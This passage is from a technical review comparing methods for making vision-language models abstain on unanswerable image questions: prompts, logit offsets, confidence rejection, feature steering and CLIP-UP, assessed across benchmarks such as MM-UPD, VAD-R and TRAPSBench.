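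A combined score can rise through caution alone. In the example, correct abstention minus over-abstention rises from 24.2 to 38.2 points when only the threshold changes, because the threshold started too high. Dual accuracy can rise for the same reason. A fairer test compares the instruction with a threshold change that produces the same rate of correct abstention.

### Adding a fixed amount to the abstention option

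Hasanov and colleagues provide such a comparison by adding a fixed amount, b, to the abstention option's logit. LLaVA-1.6 then abstains whenever its best ordinary option led the abstention option by less than b before the addition. The addition doesn't change which questions have the smallest lead, so it should change only the threshold for abstaining.

With b = 1, the tuned value, dual accuracy on absent answers was 37.5%, compared with 37.7% with the withholding instruction. This suggests the instruction did little more than lower the threshold. The instruction did better on incompatible answer sets (50.5% versus 43.5%) and incompatible images (52.3% versus 39.6%). It may have improved the model's judgement there, or b = 1 may have been a poor choice for those sets.

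The researchers also tried eight values of b from 0.5 to 10, and the results mostly rule out poor tuning. No value beat 43.5% on incompatible answer sets. The best result on incompatible images was 45.5%, with b = 5, which closes less than half the gap.

A more basic problem is that, for incompatible images, each change lowered the model's dual accuracy from 53.4%. Adding only 0.5 cut its correct abstentions from 78.1% to 56.3%. Every value of b was positive, so a negative setting did not cause this odd fall. More likely, as suggested earlier, the addition disturbed abstentions that the model would have expressed in words.

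Some of these dual accuracies are inconsistent with the other scores, as noted earlier, so the next table compares standard accuracy at the same rate of correct abstention. The figures for the fixed addition are straight-line estimates between the two nearest values of b.

| Question set | Correct abstention | Standard accuracy, instruction | Standard accuracy, fixed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 56.1% | 75.7% | about 66% |
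| Incompatible answer set | 87.2% | 73.8% | about 60% |
| Incompatible image | 97.1% | 63.0% | about 28% |
| UNK-VQA | 93.8% | 6.1% | about 5% |

By this measure, the instruction did better than a threshold change even on absent answers, where it kept about nine more points of standard accuracy. The near-tie in dual accuracy hid this because b = 1 produced far fewer abstentions than the instruction.

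The UNK-VQA results fit the caution account much better. The instruction had almost exactly the effect that a large fixed addition would have had, and it lowered the threshold for withholding much too far. The harmonic mean of answerable and unanswerable accuracy was 35.2 for the unmodified model, 38.0 with b = 2, and 11.5 with the instruction.

The advantage on the other three sets might come from more consistent replies instead of better judgement. Those sets use circular evaluation, and a fixed addition could leave many questions so close to the threshold that reordering the options changes the reply. If the instruction makes the model's choices more stable, it could raise the score without separating the two groups any better on average. The advantage almost disappears on UNK-VQA, which shows each question in only one order. Results for the individual passes would help to test this explanation.

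### Judging a question and answering it

A third possibility is that the model can already tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones but doesn't use this ability when it answers. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested this by asking models either to answer a question or to judge whether it could be answered.

The VAD-R benchmark has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. Half of the questions are unanswerable, mostly because the relevant detail is too small (52%) or hidden (44%). Language models wrote and checked the questions. A human expert reviewed 100 of the 300 test questions and confirmed the labels and explanations of 93.

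The direct prompt was the question alone, without answer options or any mention of abstaining. Under the judgement prompt, the model had to answer yes or no to "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The table shows seven of the 11 models. "Correct" means abstaining on an unanswerable question or judging it unanswerable, and "needless" means doing either for an answerable one.

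| Model | Direct, correct | Direct, needless | Judgement, correct | Judgement, needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 2.6% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
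| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

On average, the eight open models recognised 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when answering directly and 78.0% when judging whether they could be answered. The average for the three closed models rose from 16.3% to 94.9%. Some of the largest differences were on counting questions, where GPT-5.4 mini abstained on 1.6% of the unanswerable ones when answering directly but judged all of them unanswerable.

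He and Chen describe this as a disconnect between what the models represent and what they do. But needless rejections also rose, from 0% to 22.8% for the open models and from 2.0% to 31.6% for the closed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised almost every unanswerable question partly because it rejected most questions, whether or not they could be answered.

GPT-5.4 mini was much more selective, but a change of threshold can explain its results too. If its scores separate the two groups as well as its yes-or-no judgements did, and follow the bell curves of the earlier example, a threshold high enough to catch only 11.9% of the unanswerable questions would catch about one answerable question in 10,000. We would therefore expect the direct prompt's 0% from the same judgement with a very high threshold. More caution is a real improvement in such a case, because the model had been using so little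 of its ability to tell the two groups apart.

The word "reliably" also makes the judgement prompt stricter than an ordinary question. A person might guess the number on a distant sign and still agree that nobody could read it reliably. Some of the gap between the two prompts may therefore arise because models guess when asked for an answer, rather than because they fail to notice the problem.

He and Chen looked for the distinction inside two Qwen2.5-VL models using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. From 1,226 training questions, they calculated the direction from the average activity on unanswerable questions to the average on answerable ones. They measured how well position along this direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions among 326 others.

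For the 3-billion-parameter model, the direction found with the judgement prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 92.0% on activity recorded with that prompt and 90.0% on activity recorded with the direct prompt. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model were 94.5% and 94.0%. The models' activity therefore contained information about answerability even when they were about to answer almost every question. This suggests that the judgement prompt mainly changed how the models used this information and added little to it.

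However, a probe shows only that a trained classifier can extract the information, not that the model can use it. He and Chen trained the smaller model to turn its internal signal into an explicit decision to answer or abstain before replying, which raised the share of correct decisions on VAD-R from 56.7% to 86.3%. But the signal seems fairly specific to VAD-R. The trained model's score had an AUROC of 93.0% there and only 57.7% on UNK-VQA, and a general signal of whether a question is answerable should have transferred better.

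VAD-R also has no lists of options, so it can't show whether models detect that the right option is missing. Probing for this with MM-UPD would be difficult because its absent-answer questions can be identified without the images. He and Chen trained a probe on the internal activity produced by the questions and options alone, and it identified absent-answer questions with 99.8% accuracy, presumably because their lists are one option shorter. The probe reached 98.1% on incompatible answer sets, which is less of a concern because the mismatch there is supposed to be visible in the text. It did no better than chance on incompatible images.

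### Selective gains and general caution in TRAPSBench

In TRAPSBench, the guided prompt, which allows models to say "I don't know", raised correct abstention for all 16 VLMs. Pramono and colleagues also report how often each model abstained on the answerable videos, which makes it possible to estimate the effect that a lower threshold for abstaining would have had by itself.

The last column of the table shows estimates from doing this with the bell curves from the earlier example. The calculation takes the separation between the two groups from the results with the standard prompt, then lowers the threshold until correct abstention reaches its level with the guided prompt. The estimates are rough because each rate is an average over four sets of videos.

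| Model | Needless, standard prompt | Needless, guided prompt | Needless if only the threshold had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5% | 4.2% | 24% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.6% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% | 4.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 1.4% | 2.8% | 7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 9.6% | 12.7% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.1% | 8.9% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.8% | 25.6% | 15% |

The first four models abstained needlessly much less often than they would have if the instruction had only lowered their threshold for abstaining. The clearest case is GPT-5 High on videos where a wall hides the outcome. With the standard prompt, it abstained on 1.3% of the unanswerable videos and 0.7% of the answerable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. With the guided prompt, the rates were 74.4% and 2.0%. Either the instruction improved the model's judgement, or the model could already tell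 which videos were answerable and the standard prompt kept it from using that ability in its replies.

The three smallest models were less selective. LLaVA-Video-7B did about as well as a change of threshold alone would predict, while Qwen3-VL 8B and Gemma 4 E4B did worse. Gemma's extra caution may still have been useful. Its needless abstentions rose by 22.8 points but its accuracy on answerable videos fell by only one point, so most of the new abstentions seem to have replaced wrong answers. Some replies may count as both abstentions and correct answers, because the judges could credit a right answer that a model mentioned while abstaining.

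Pramono and colleagues' main score multiplies accuracy by the difference between correct and needless abstention. This difference can rise through caution alone, although they present it as a measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of video apart. Gemma's main score rose from 0.160 to 0.215 with the guided prompt, even though the model told the two kinds apart less well by the bell-curve estimate.

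The probes tested whether three of the models represent missing evidence internally. A classifier learned to recognise one kind of unanswerable case and was then tested on another. For example, it might learn from videos in which the outcome is hidden, then be tested on videos that end before a chaotic motion has settled. This makes it harder for the classifier to succeed just by recognising a wall or a shortened video.

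For Qwen3-VL 8B, the AUROC averaged 79% over 12 such tests, ranging from 57% to 91%. The average was 77% when the researchers used only unanswerable cases that the model had answered confidently, so the signal was present even when the model failed to abstain. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each test.

These results support Pramono and colleagues' conclusion that the guided prompt lets a signal already present in the models affect their answers. But the three models they could probe had the least selective gains.

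Other results make the conclusion less certain. The researchers classified about 100 confident but unsupported replies from each of six models, and 87–99% of these described things that the video didn't show. The models that reason before answering expressed doubt in only 17–24% of their reasoning traces. Many errors therefore seem to involve invented evidence as well as reluctance to say "I don't know". An instruction to abstain when evidence is missing may not help if the model treats the invented evidence as real.

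The models also don't seem to have a single score for missing evidence. With the guided prompt, adding activity associated with hidden outcomes or unobservable details raised Qwen3-VL 8B's needless abstentions from 11% to 75%. Adding activity from the chaotic videos and from questions with false premises raised them only to 15%. An instruction that makes a model more cautious about one kind of problem might therefore have little effect on its caution about another, though Pramono and colleagues didn't test instructions aimed at particular kinds of problem.

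The models also abstained about four times as often when the question itself was flawed as when the video lacked evidence. This ratio is based partly on an earlier evaluation, and the difference may be smaller, judging by some later figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct abstention on chaotic videos, for example, was 6.5% in the earlier evaluation and 16.9% in the later one.

### Why guessing pays

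How researchers score models may explain why the threshold for abstaining starts so high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, proposes tests that penalise wrong answers by a stated amount. They published a related article in *Nature* in 2026.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

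p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to

p > t

The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. An ordinary test has no penalty, so t = 0, which creates the incentive to guess described earlier.

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.) The penalty plays the same role as c in the earlier break-even calculation. A developer who thinks a wrong choice deserves a 3-point penalty should want the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

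MM-UPD, by contrast, gives a correct abstention the same credit as a correct answer. If each question were scored separately, a model would do best by abstaining whenever "no option is right" seemed more probable than its best option. That probability depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up half of MM-UPD, so a model tuned to it could be too cautious for ordinary use.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

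*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the confidence threshold t in the test's instructions. The best policy for any t would then be to answer when the probability of being right exceeds t and otherwise reply "I don't know". Without a stated t, an instruction such as "Do not guess" leaves the required confidence unclear, since it could mean 60% or 99%.

A stated t could give a developer the control that an ordinary withholding instruction lacks. On UNK-VQA, the instruction pushed LLaVA-1.6 far past the best threshold, and the prompt gave no way to ask for a smaller change. Stating t would work only if the model's confidence influenced its decision to abstain and the model could adjust that decision to the stated value.

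In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on text-only questions. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured each model's confidence in its choice when it couldn't abstain.

They then added a fifth option for abstaining. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, and told them to choose the fifth option if they saw no clearly correct one. This combines an escape option with a withholding instruction. Every question had a correct answer, so every abstention was an over-abstention as defined here.

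The models tended to abstain on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues estimated each model's implicit threshold as the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the alternatives they tested, which included the subject of the question and how easily a search could find relevant information. Many of these over-abstentions would therefore have replaced answers that were likely to be wrong.

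To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. The model abstained less when they strengthened the pattern associated with high confidence, and more when they weakened it. The effect came mostly from changes in Gemma's confidence in the options, and less from changes in the rule that turned confidence into a decision.

In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating was above a stated threshold. The researchers varied the threshold and report that the models used their confidence to follow the instruction. This supports the idea that a number in the prompt can control how often a model abstains, but it may not work for every model. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when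 given the fifth option.

The experiment doesn't show that a stated threshold would help when no option is right. Wang and colleagues tested VLMs on videos with the right option missing and found that they were about as confident in a wrong option as they had been when the right one was listed. If a model is 95% confident that a picture of rain shows "windy", even t = 0.9 won't make it abstain. Raising t further would mostly make it abstain on other questions.

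There seems to be no test of a threshold stated in the prompt on unanswerable image questions. An experimenter could run MM-UPD with the threshold t set to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and compare the results with those from adding fixed amounts to the abstention option's logit. If both methods gave the same standard accuracy at each rate of correct abstention, the stated threshold would be changing only the model's caution. Higher standard accuracy with the stated threshold would suggest better judgement, provided the advantage also appeared in single passes.

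## How the two prompts compare with other methods

By 2025, newer models had raised the scores that alternatives to the two prompts must beat. Miyai and colleagues ran MM-UPD on 22 models, and the best dual accuracies came from InternVL2-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters, when it was given the withholding instruction. It scored 67.9% on absent answers (43.5% with the base prompt), 75.7% on incompatible answer sets (45.0%) and 80.6% on incompatible images (42.7%). The instruction closed between half and four-fifths of the gap between the model's base scores and its letter-only accuracy on standard questions.

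Other methods could still improve on the prompts, which fail on some models. With the instruction, the score of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, one of the smallest models tested, fell from 22.2% to 0.1% on questions whose correct answer was missing from the options.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Self-reflection asks it afterwards whether its answer was right. Miyai and colleagues report that both methods helped models whose weakness was in the language part, which decides whether to refuse, rather than in reading the image. This makes sense because reasoning can use only what the visual part has passed on. When a picture shows rain but the options don't include it, a model might pick "windy" out of habit. Writing "the picture shows rain" first gives it a chance to notice that rain isn't listed, but only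 if it has registered the rain.

Self-reflection can also do worse than a prompt. On incompatible images, GPT-4o's dual accuracy was 57.9% with self-reflection, compared with 65.2% with the base prompt, 66.0% with the instruction and 69.4% with the escape option. Its standard accuracy with self-reflection was 61.8%. With the base prompt it must have been at least 65.2%, because dual accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

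Hasanov and colleagues tested P(True), a method similar to self-reflection. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and withdrew the answer if the probability of the reply "True" fell below a threshold tuned on separate questions. With LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3.5-2B, P(True) gave higher dual accuracy than their general withholding instruction did for absent answers and incompatible images, but lower for incompatible answer sets.

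The results on reasoning seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, which also included instructions on when to choose "None of the above", nearly tripled how often Qwen3-VL detected that the answer was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning interventions made text-only models worse at abstaining. Ma and colleagues found that reasoning models were more sensitive to faulty mathematics problems but often failed to reach a conclusion in their replies.

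These experiments changed different things, so all three results could be true. A step-by-step prompt lets the model check each option without changing its weights. Extra training in reasoning does change the weights, and if that training rewards only right answers to solvable problems, it would strengthen the model's tendency to answer. A model's reasoning can also identify a flaw in the question and still end in an answer, so detecting more flaws doesn't guarantee more abstention. To settle the matter for images, an experimenter would have to run the same VLM with and without reasoning on paired questions, with the same escape option and instruction each time. Until then, a developer can't assume that switching to a reasoning model will replace a withholding instruction.

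### Rejecting low-confidence answers

A developer can also let the model answer as usual and replace the answer with an abstention if the model's confidence is too low. Besides P(True), Hasanov and colleagues tested five measures of confidence:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer
- the highest probability that the model gave to any token (maximum softmax probability)
- predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens
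- semantic entropy, which measures how much five sampled replies disagree in meaning
- a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the model states in words

For LLaVA-1.6, the first two measures gave identical results on all three MM-UPD sets. When the model replies with a single letter under greedy decoding, that letter is the most probable token, so both measures rank the answers in the same order.

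The table gives dual accuracies in per cent. It leaves out maximum softmax probability and includes feature steering, which the next part explains. "Unmodified" means the researchers added neither the general instruction nor another method.

| Method | LLaVA-1.6, AAD | LLaVA-1.6, IASD | LLaVA-1.6, IVQD | Qwen3.5-2B, AAD | Qwen3.5-2B, IASD | Qwen3.5-2B, IVQD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 31.2 |
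| Withholding instruction | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| P(True) | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| Log-probability | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 54.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 40.3 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 36.9 | 42.3 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 47.1 | 34.3 |
| Stated confidence | 25.7 | 39.7 | 54.7 | 37.6 | 41.6 | 31.7 |
| Feature steering | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 50.7 |
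| Steering and instruction | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 60.0 | 54.4 |

Predictive entropy beat the instruction in five of the six columns, by up to 15.3 points for Qwen3.5-2B on absent answers. The more elaborate semantic entropy did worse than the simple token measures everywhere, and stated confidence hardly changed Qwen's scores.

The gain on absent-answer questions is surprising, because Wang and colleagues found VLMs about as confident in a wrong option as in the right one. LLaVA-1.6's confidence evidently contained some information, since rejection by log-probability turned about 69% of its failures on these questions into correct abstentions. The method also rejected about 24% of the model's correct answers to standard questions.

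With rejection, standard accuracy still fell sharply, from 81.1% to 61.6%, compared with 75.7% under the instruction. But the model correctly abstained on 78.7% of the absent-answer questions instead of 56.1%. If all errors are equally serious, rejection does better than the instruction only when more than about 38% of the questions are unanswerable. The researchers chose the threshold to maximise dual accuracy, which gives standard and unanswerable questions equal weight. A developer who expects few unanswerable questions can choose a lower confidence threshold, while an instruction has no such setting.

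Some of LLaVA-1.6's results on incompatible images can't come from rejection alone. Rejection can't add correct answers, yet standard accuracy rose from 76.3% to 78.3% with four of the six measures. The results for those four measures must come from different replies or a different way of marking them, so differences of a point or two in the standard accuracy column mean little.

On UNK-VQA, where the instruction had sharply lowered LLaVA-1.6's harmonic mean, all six measures raised it slightly, from 35.2 to between 36.4 and 37.3. On the text-only MuSiQue questions, the instruction lowered Qwen3.5-2B's harmonic mean from 61.1 to 51.6, while the rejection methods left it at 60.3 or above.

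### Steering internal features

Dr. No, the main method Hasanov and colleagues propose, changes the model's internal activity before the model answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity at one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

To find useful features, the researchers built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images, of which 20,000 had one of four flaws. They kept the flawed questions on which the unmodified model abstained and the sound ones that it answered correctly. They then looked for features that were much more active in one group than in the other. When the model processes a new question, the method changes its activity h at the chosen layer to

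h + gα(v_A − v_C)

Here v_A is the sum of the directions of three features associated with abstaining, v_C is the same sum for three features associated with answering, and α sets the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the question already activates the abstention features, so the method should only slightly change the model's response to sound questions.

Steering with the selected features raised LLaVA-1.6's dual accuracy, averaged over the three MM-UPD sets, from 38.4% to 44.4%. Random features gave 38.1%, and steering the raw activity without the autoencoder gave about 40%.

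With LLaVA-1.6, steering did better than the instruction on incompatible images (57.6% against 52.3%) but worse on absent answers (30.2% against 37.7%) and incompatible answer sets (45.5% against 50.5%). These results contradict Hasanov and colleagues' claim that steering improves on both the unmodified model and the instruction across all three sets. The claim doesn't hold for steering combined with the instruction either, because the combination scored 52.5% on incompatible images, below the unmodified model's 53.4%.

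The claim is true of Qwen3.5-2B, for which steering beat the instruction on all three sets. But for that model, the three token-based measures and P(True) beat steering on incompatible images, and predictive entropy and P(True) also beat it on absent answers.

For LLaVA-1.6, the average dual accuracy was 46.8% with the instruction (95% confidence interval 45.8–50.4), 44.4% with steering (38.4–46.9) and 49.2% with both (46.5–51.5). The intervals overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain.

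Steering looks better when unanswerable questions are rare, because it barely lowers standard accuracy. On the three MM-UPD sets, LLaVA-1.6 lost 0.7 to 1.2 points with steering and 5.0 to 13.3 with the instruction. The table applies the earlier break-even calculation, which treats all errors as equally serious.

| Question set | Steering beats the unmodified model above | The instruction beats steering above |
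|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | 7.5% unanswerable | 23.6% unanswerable |
| Incompatible answer set | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| Incompatible image | 15.6% | 49.2% |
| UNK-VQA | 26.0% | 36.9% |

For example, if 15% of the questions had a missing answer, steering would be the best of the three choices for LLaVA-1.6. The lower limits depend on very small losses, since 0.7 points is about six of the 820 questions.

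Steering seems to have an advantage only when it is mild. Raising the strength from 2 to 7 increased correct abstention on absent answers to 55.7%, almost the same as the instruction's 56.1%, but reduced standard accuracy to 62.9%, compared with the instruction's 75.7%. On incompatible images, the strongest setting did worse than the instruction on both measures. The two methods came closest on incompatible answer sets, where a strength of 6 gave 86.9% correct abstention and 72.9% standard accuracy, compared with 87.2% and 73.8% for the instruction.

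On the three sets of text mathematics questions, steering gave Qwen3.5-2B an average harmonic mean of 77.6, compared with 74.2 for the instruction and 76.1 for the best rejection method. Adding the instruction to steering lowered the score to 65.7, so combining the two doesn't always help.

### Scores that do not fit together

Some of the dual accuracies that Hasanov and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.6 are lower than is possible given their reported standard and unanswerable accuracies. On incompatible answer sets, the dual accuracies are too low for all 12 methods and baselines, by up to 10.5 points. On incompatible images, they are too low for seven of the 12, and on absent answers, only for predictive entropy, by 0.2 points.

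The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy. It describes circular evaluation as the rule for every MM-UPD example and gives no looser rule for the standard and unanswerable scores.

This matters most for steering's one win over the instruction on LLaVA-1.6. On incompatible images, the average of standard and unanswerable accuracy is 79.9% for steering and 80.1% for the instruction, so steering's 5.3-point lead appears only in dual accuracy. Steering may still be better at handling both halves of the same pair, but the evidence for that is the dual accuracy score, which doesn't fit the other scores.

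The tests of steering strength contain another contradiction. According to their caption for MM-UPD, the withholding instruction was on, but the results at strength 2 are identical to the main results for steering without it, so at least one of these descriptions is wrong. If the instruction was on, the results at strengths 6 and 7 reflect steering and the instruction together, and are weaker evidence about steering alone.

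### Training on unanswerable questions

LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored higher with fine-tuning than with the instruction on two of the three sets. When Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 10,000 questions in 2024, its dual accuracy was 63.8% on absent answers, 73.3% on incompatible answer sets and 70.2% on incompatible images. In their 2025 results, the original model scored 55.1%, 61.8% and 72.5% with only the instruction.

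InternVL2-40B, a newer model without this fine-tuning, was given the instruction and beat the fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-34B on all three sets, by 4.1, 2.4 and 10.4 points. It is also somewhat larger, so its newer training may not be the only reason. A developer who can change models may find it simpler to upgrade and add a sentence to the prompt than to fine-tune an old model.

Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) argue in *CLIP-UP* that fine-tuning on questions about images also harms the model's performance on other tasks. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and gives the model an extra signal about whether the text fits the image.

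The signal comes from Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give similar vectors to an image and a matching description. CLIP-UP joins the question to each option, as in "What color is the dress? Blue", and encodes each combination. It then multiplies each text vector by the image vector, element by element. The sum of these products is the usual similarity score, but CLIP-UP keeps the full list of products, which holds more information. The list for a correct option should contain high values, so when no option is correct, the values in all the lists should be low.

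A linear layer turns the lists into one extra input vector for the language model. Vardi and colleagues trained this layer on 699 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, with "I cannot answer" as the target reply for the unanswerable ones. A second version also uses LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's frozen weights, and feeds the image-text signal into those matrices.

They compared both versions with MM-UPD's two prompts and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The table gives each method's dual accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three sets.

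| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision | InternVL3-8B | Ovis2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 4.9 | 0.9 | 39.5 | 42.4 |
| Escape option | 38.1 | 32.7 | 60.1 | 63.6 |
| Withholding instruction | 31.4 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 71.7 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 50.3 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| CLIP-UP, extra vector only | 51.2 | 54.1 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| CLIP-UP with LoRA | 53.1 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

CLIP-UP with LoRA beat the better of the two prompts by 15.0 points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.3 for Phi-3.5, 8.8 for InternVL3 and 8.9 for Ovis2, even though the prompts' wording matched the flaw in each set. But for InternVL3, the instruction came within 1.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning, so training by itself doesn't guarantee a large advantage over a prompt.

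The effect on standard accuracy also varied. For Ovis2, CLIP-UP with LoRA had slightly higher standard accuracy than the instruction (87.5% against 87.0%) and correctly abstained on more of the unanswerable questions (90.2% against 80.2%), so it does better overall whatever share of the questions is unanswerable. For LLaVA-1.5, CLIP-UP with LoRA had standard accuracy 5.2 points lower than the escape option, and it does better overall only when at least 14% of the questions are unanswerable.

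Part of CLIP-UP's gain has little to do with image-text similarity. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers replaced the similarity signal with a trained vector that was the same for every question, which works rather like an instruction written in numbers. This constant vector reached a dual accuracy of 45.3%, above both written prompts. The version of CLIP-UP with only the extra vector scored 51.2%, 13.1 points above the escape option, and the constant vector accounts for more than half of that lead. The quality of the similarity signal also matters, since replacing Structure-CLIP with an ordinary CLIP model lowered the score to 39.0%.

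Trained methods may also have had an unintended cue that the correct answer was missing. Deleting the correct option shortens the list, which is how He and Chen's probe could recognise these questions without the image. CLIP-UP's training questions are shortened in the same way, and the method fills the missing places with blank text, so the length of the list is easy to detect from its input. Hasanov and colleagues avoided this problem when they looked for features to steer, because they replaced the deleted answer with another wrong one. Developers may gain less from CLIP-UP or fine-tuning than MM-UPD suggests if their lists without a correct answer are as long as those with one.

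Vardi and colleagues also tested a prompt that demands a letter but offers no escape option, which the 2024 comparison did not include. Under this prompt, InternVL3-8B abstained on none of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44.5% under the base prompt and 66.5% with the escape option. When both prompts demanded a letter, adding the escape option raised the model's dual accuracy from zero to 60.1%, a much larger effect than the comparison with the base prompt suggests.

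The results were more mixed on RGQA, a set of open questions about images with no lists of options. The researchers told models to reply "I cannot answer" when the information was insufficient. This raised Ovis2's correct abstentions from 12.2% to 94.4%, but its standard accuracy fell from 69.6% to 29.4%. With CLIP-UP and LoRA, Ovis2 had 74.1% correct abstention and 62.6% standard accuracy. InternVL3 did much better with the instruction, with 55.2% correct abstention and 67.3% standard accuracy, compared with 67.0% and 66.1% for CLIP-UP with LoRA. Vardi and colleagues don't expect their method to help with very general questions that fit almost any picture, such as "What is in this image?"

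### Data, access and running cost

The methods differ at least as much in what they require as in their scores.

| Method | Labelled examples | Access to the model | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape option or instruction | None | Prompt text | A few more words to read |
| Chain-of-thought | None | Prompt text | A longer reply |
| Self-reflection | None | Prompt text | A second reply |
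| Rejection by token probability | Enough to set a threshold | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Enough to set a threshold | Repeated sampling | Five replies to compare |
| Feature steering | 25,000, plus a tuning set | Internal activity and a matching autoencoder | About 1% more time |
| CLIP-UP | 699 pairs for training | Internal inputs, and training through the model | Encoding the image and each option |
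| Fine-tuning in 2024 | About 10,000 | Weights | None |

A developer whose commercial model returns only text is limited to the prompts, reasoning, self-reflection, and confidence measures that don't need token probabilities. Rejection by token probability takes the least computation of the alternatives that often beat the instruction, but it works only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

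Steering adds little time. In a test by Hasanov and colleagues, ten questions took 847 milliseconds with steering and 839 without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Steering also used an extra 0.5 GiB of graphics memory. Preparation takes more work. The researchers used autoencoders that others had already trained for LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3.5-2B, but a developer may not find one for another model. The best settings also changed with the questions. For LLaVA-1.6, the researchers steered layer 16 at strength 2 on MM-UPD, but layer 24 at strength 5 on UNK-VQA, so a new kind of question may require a new search for settings.
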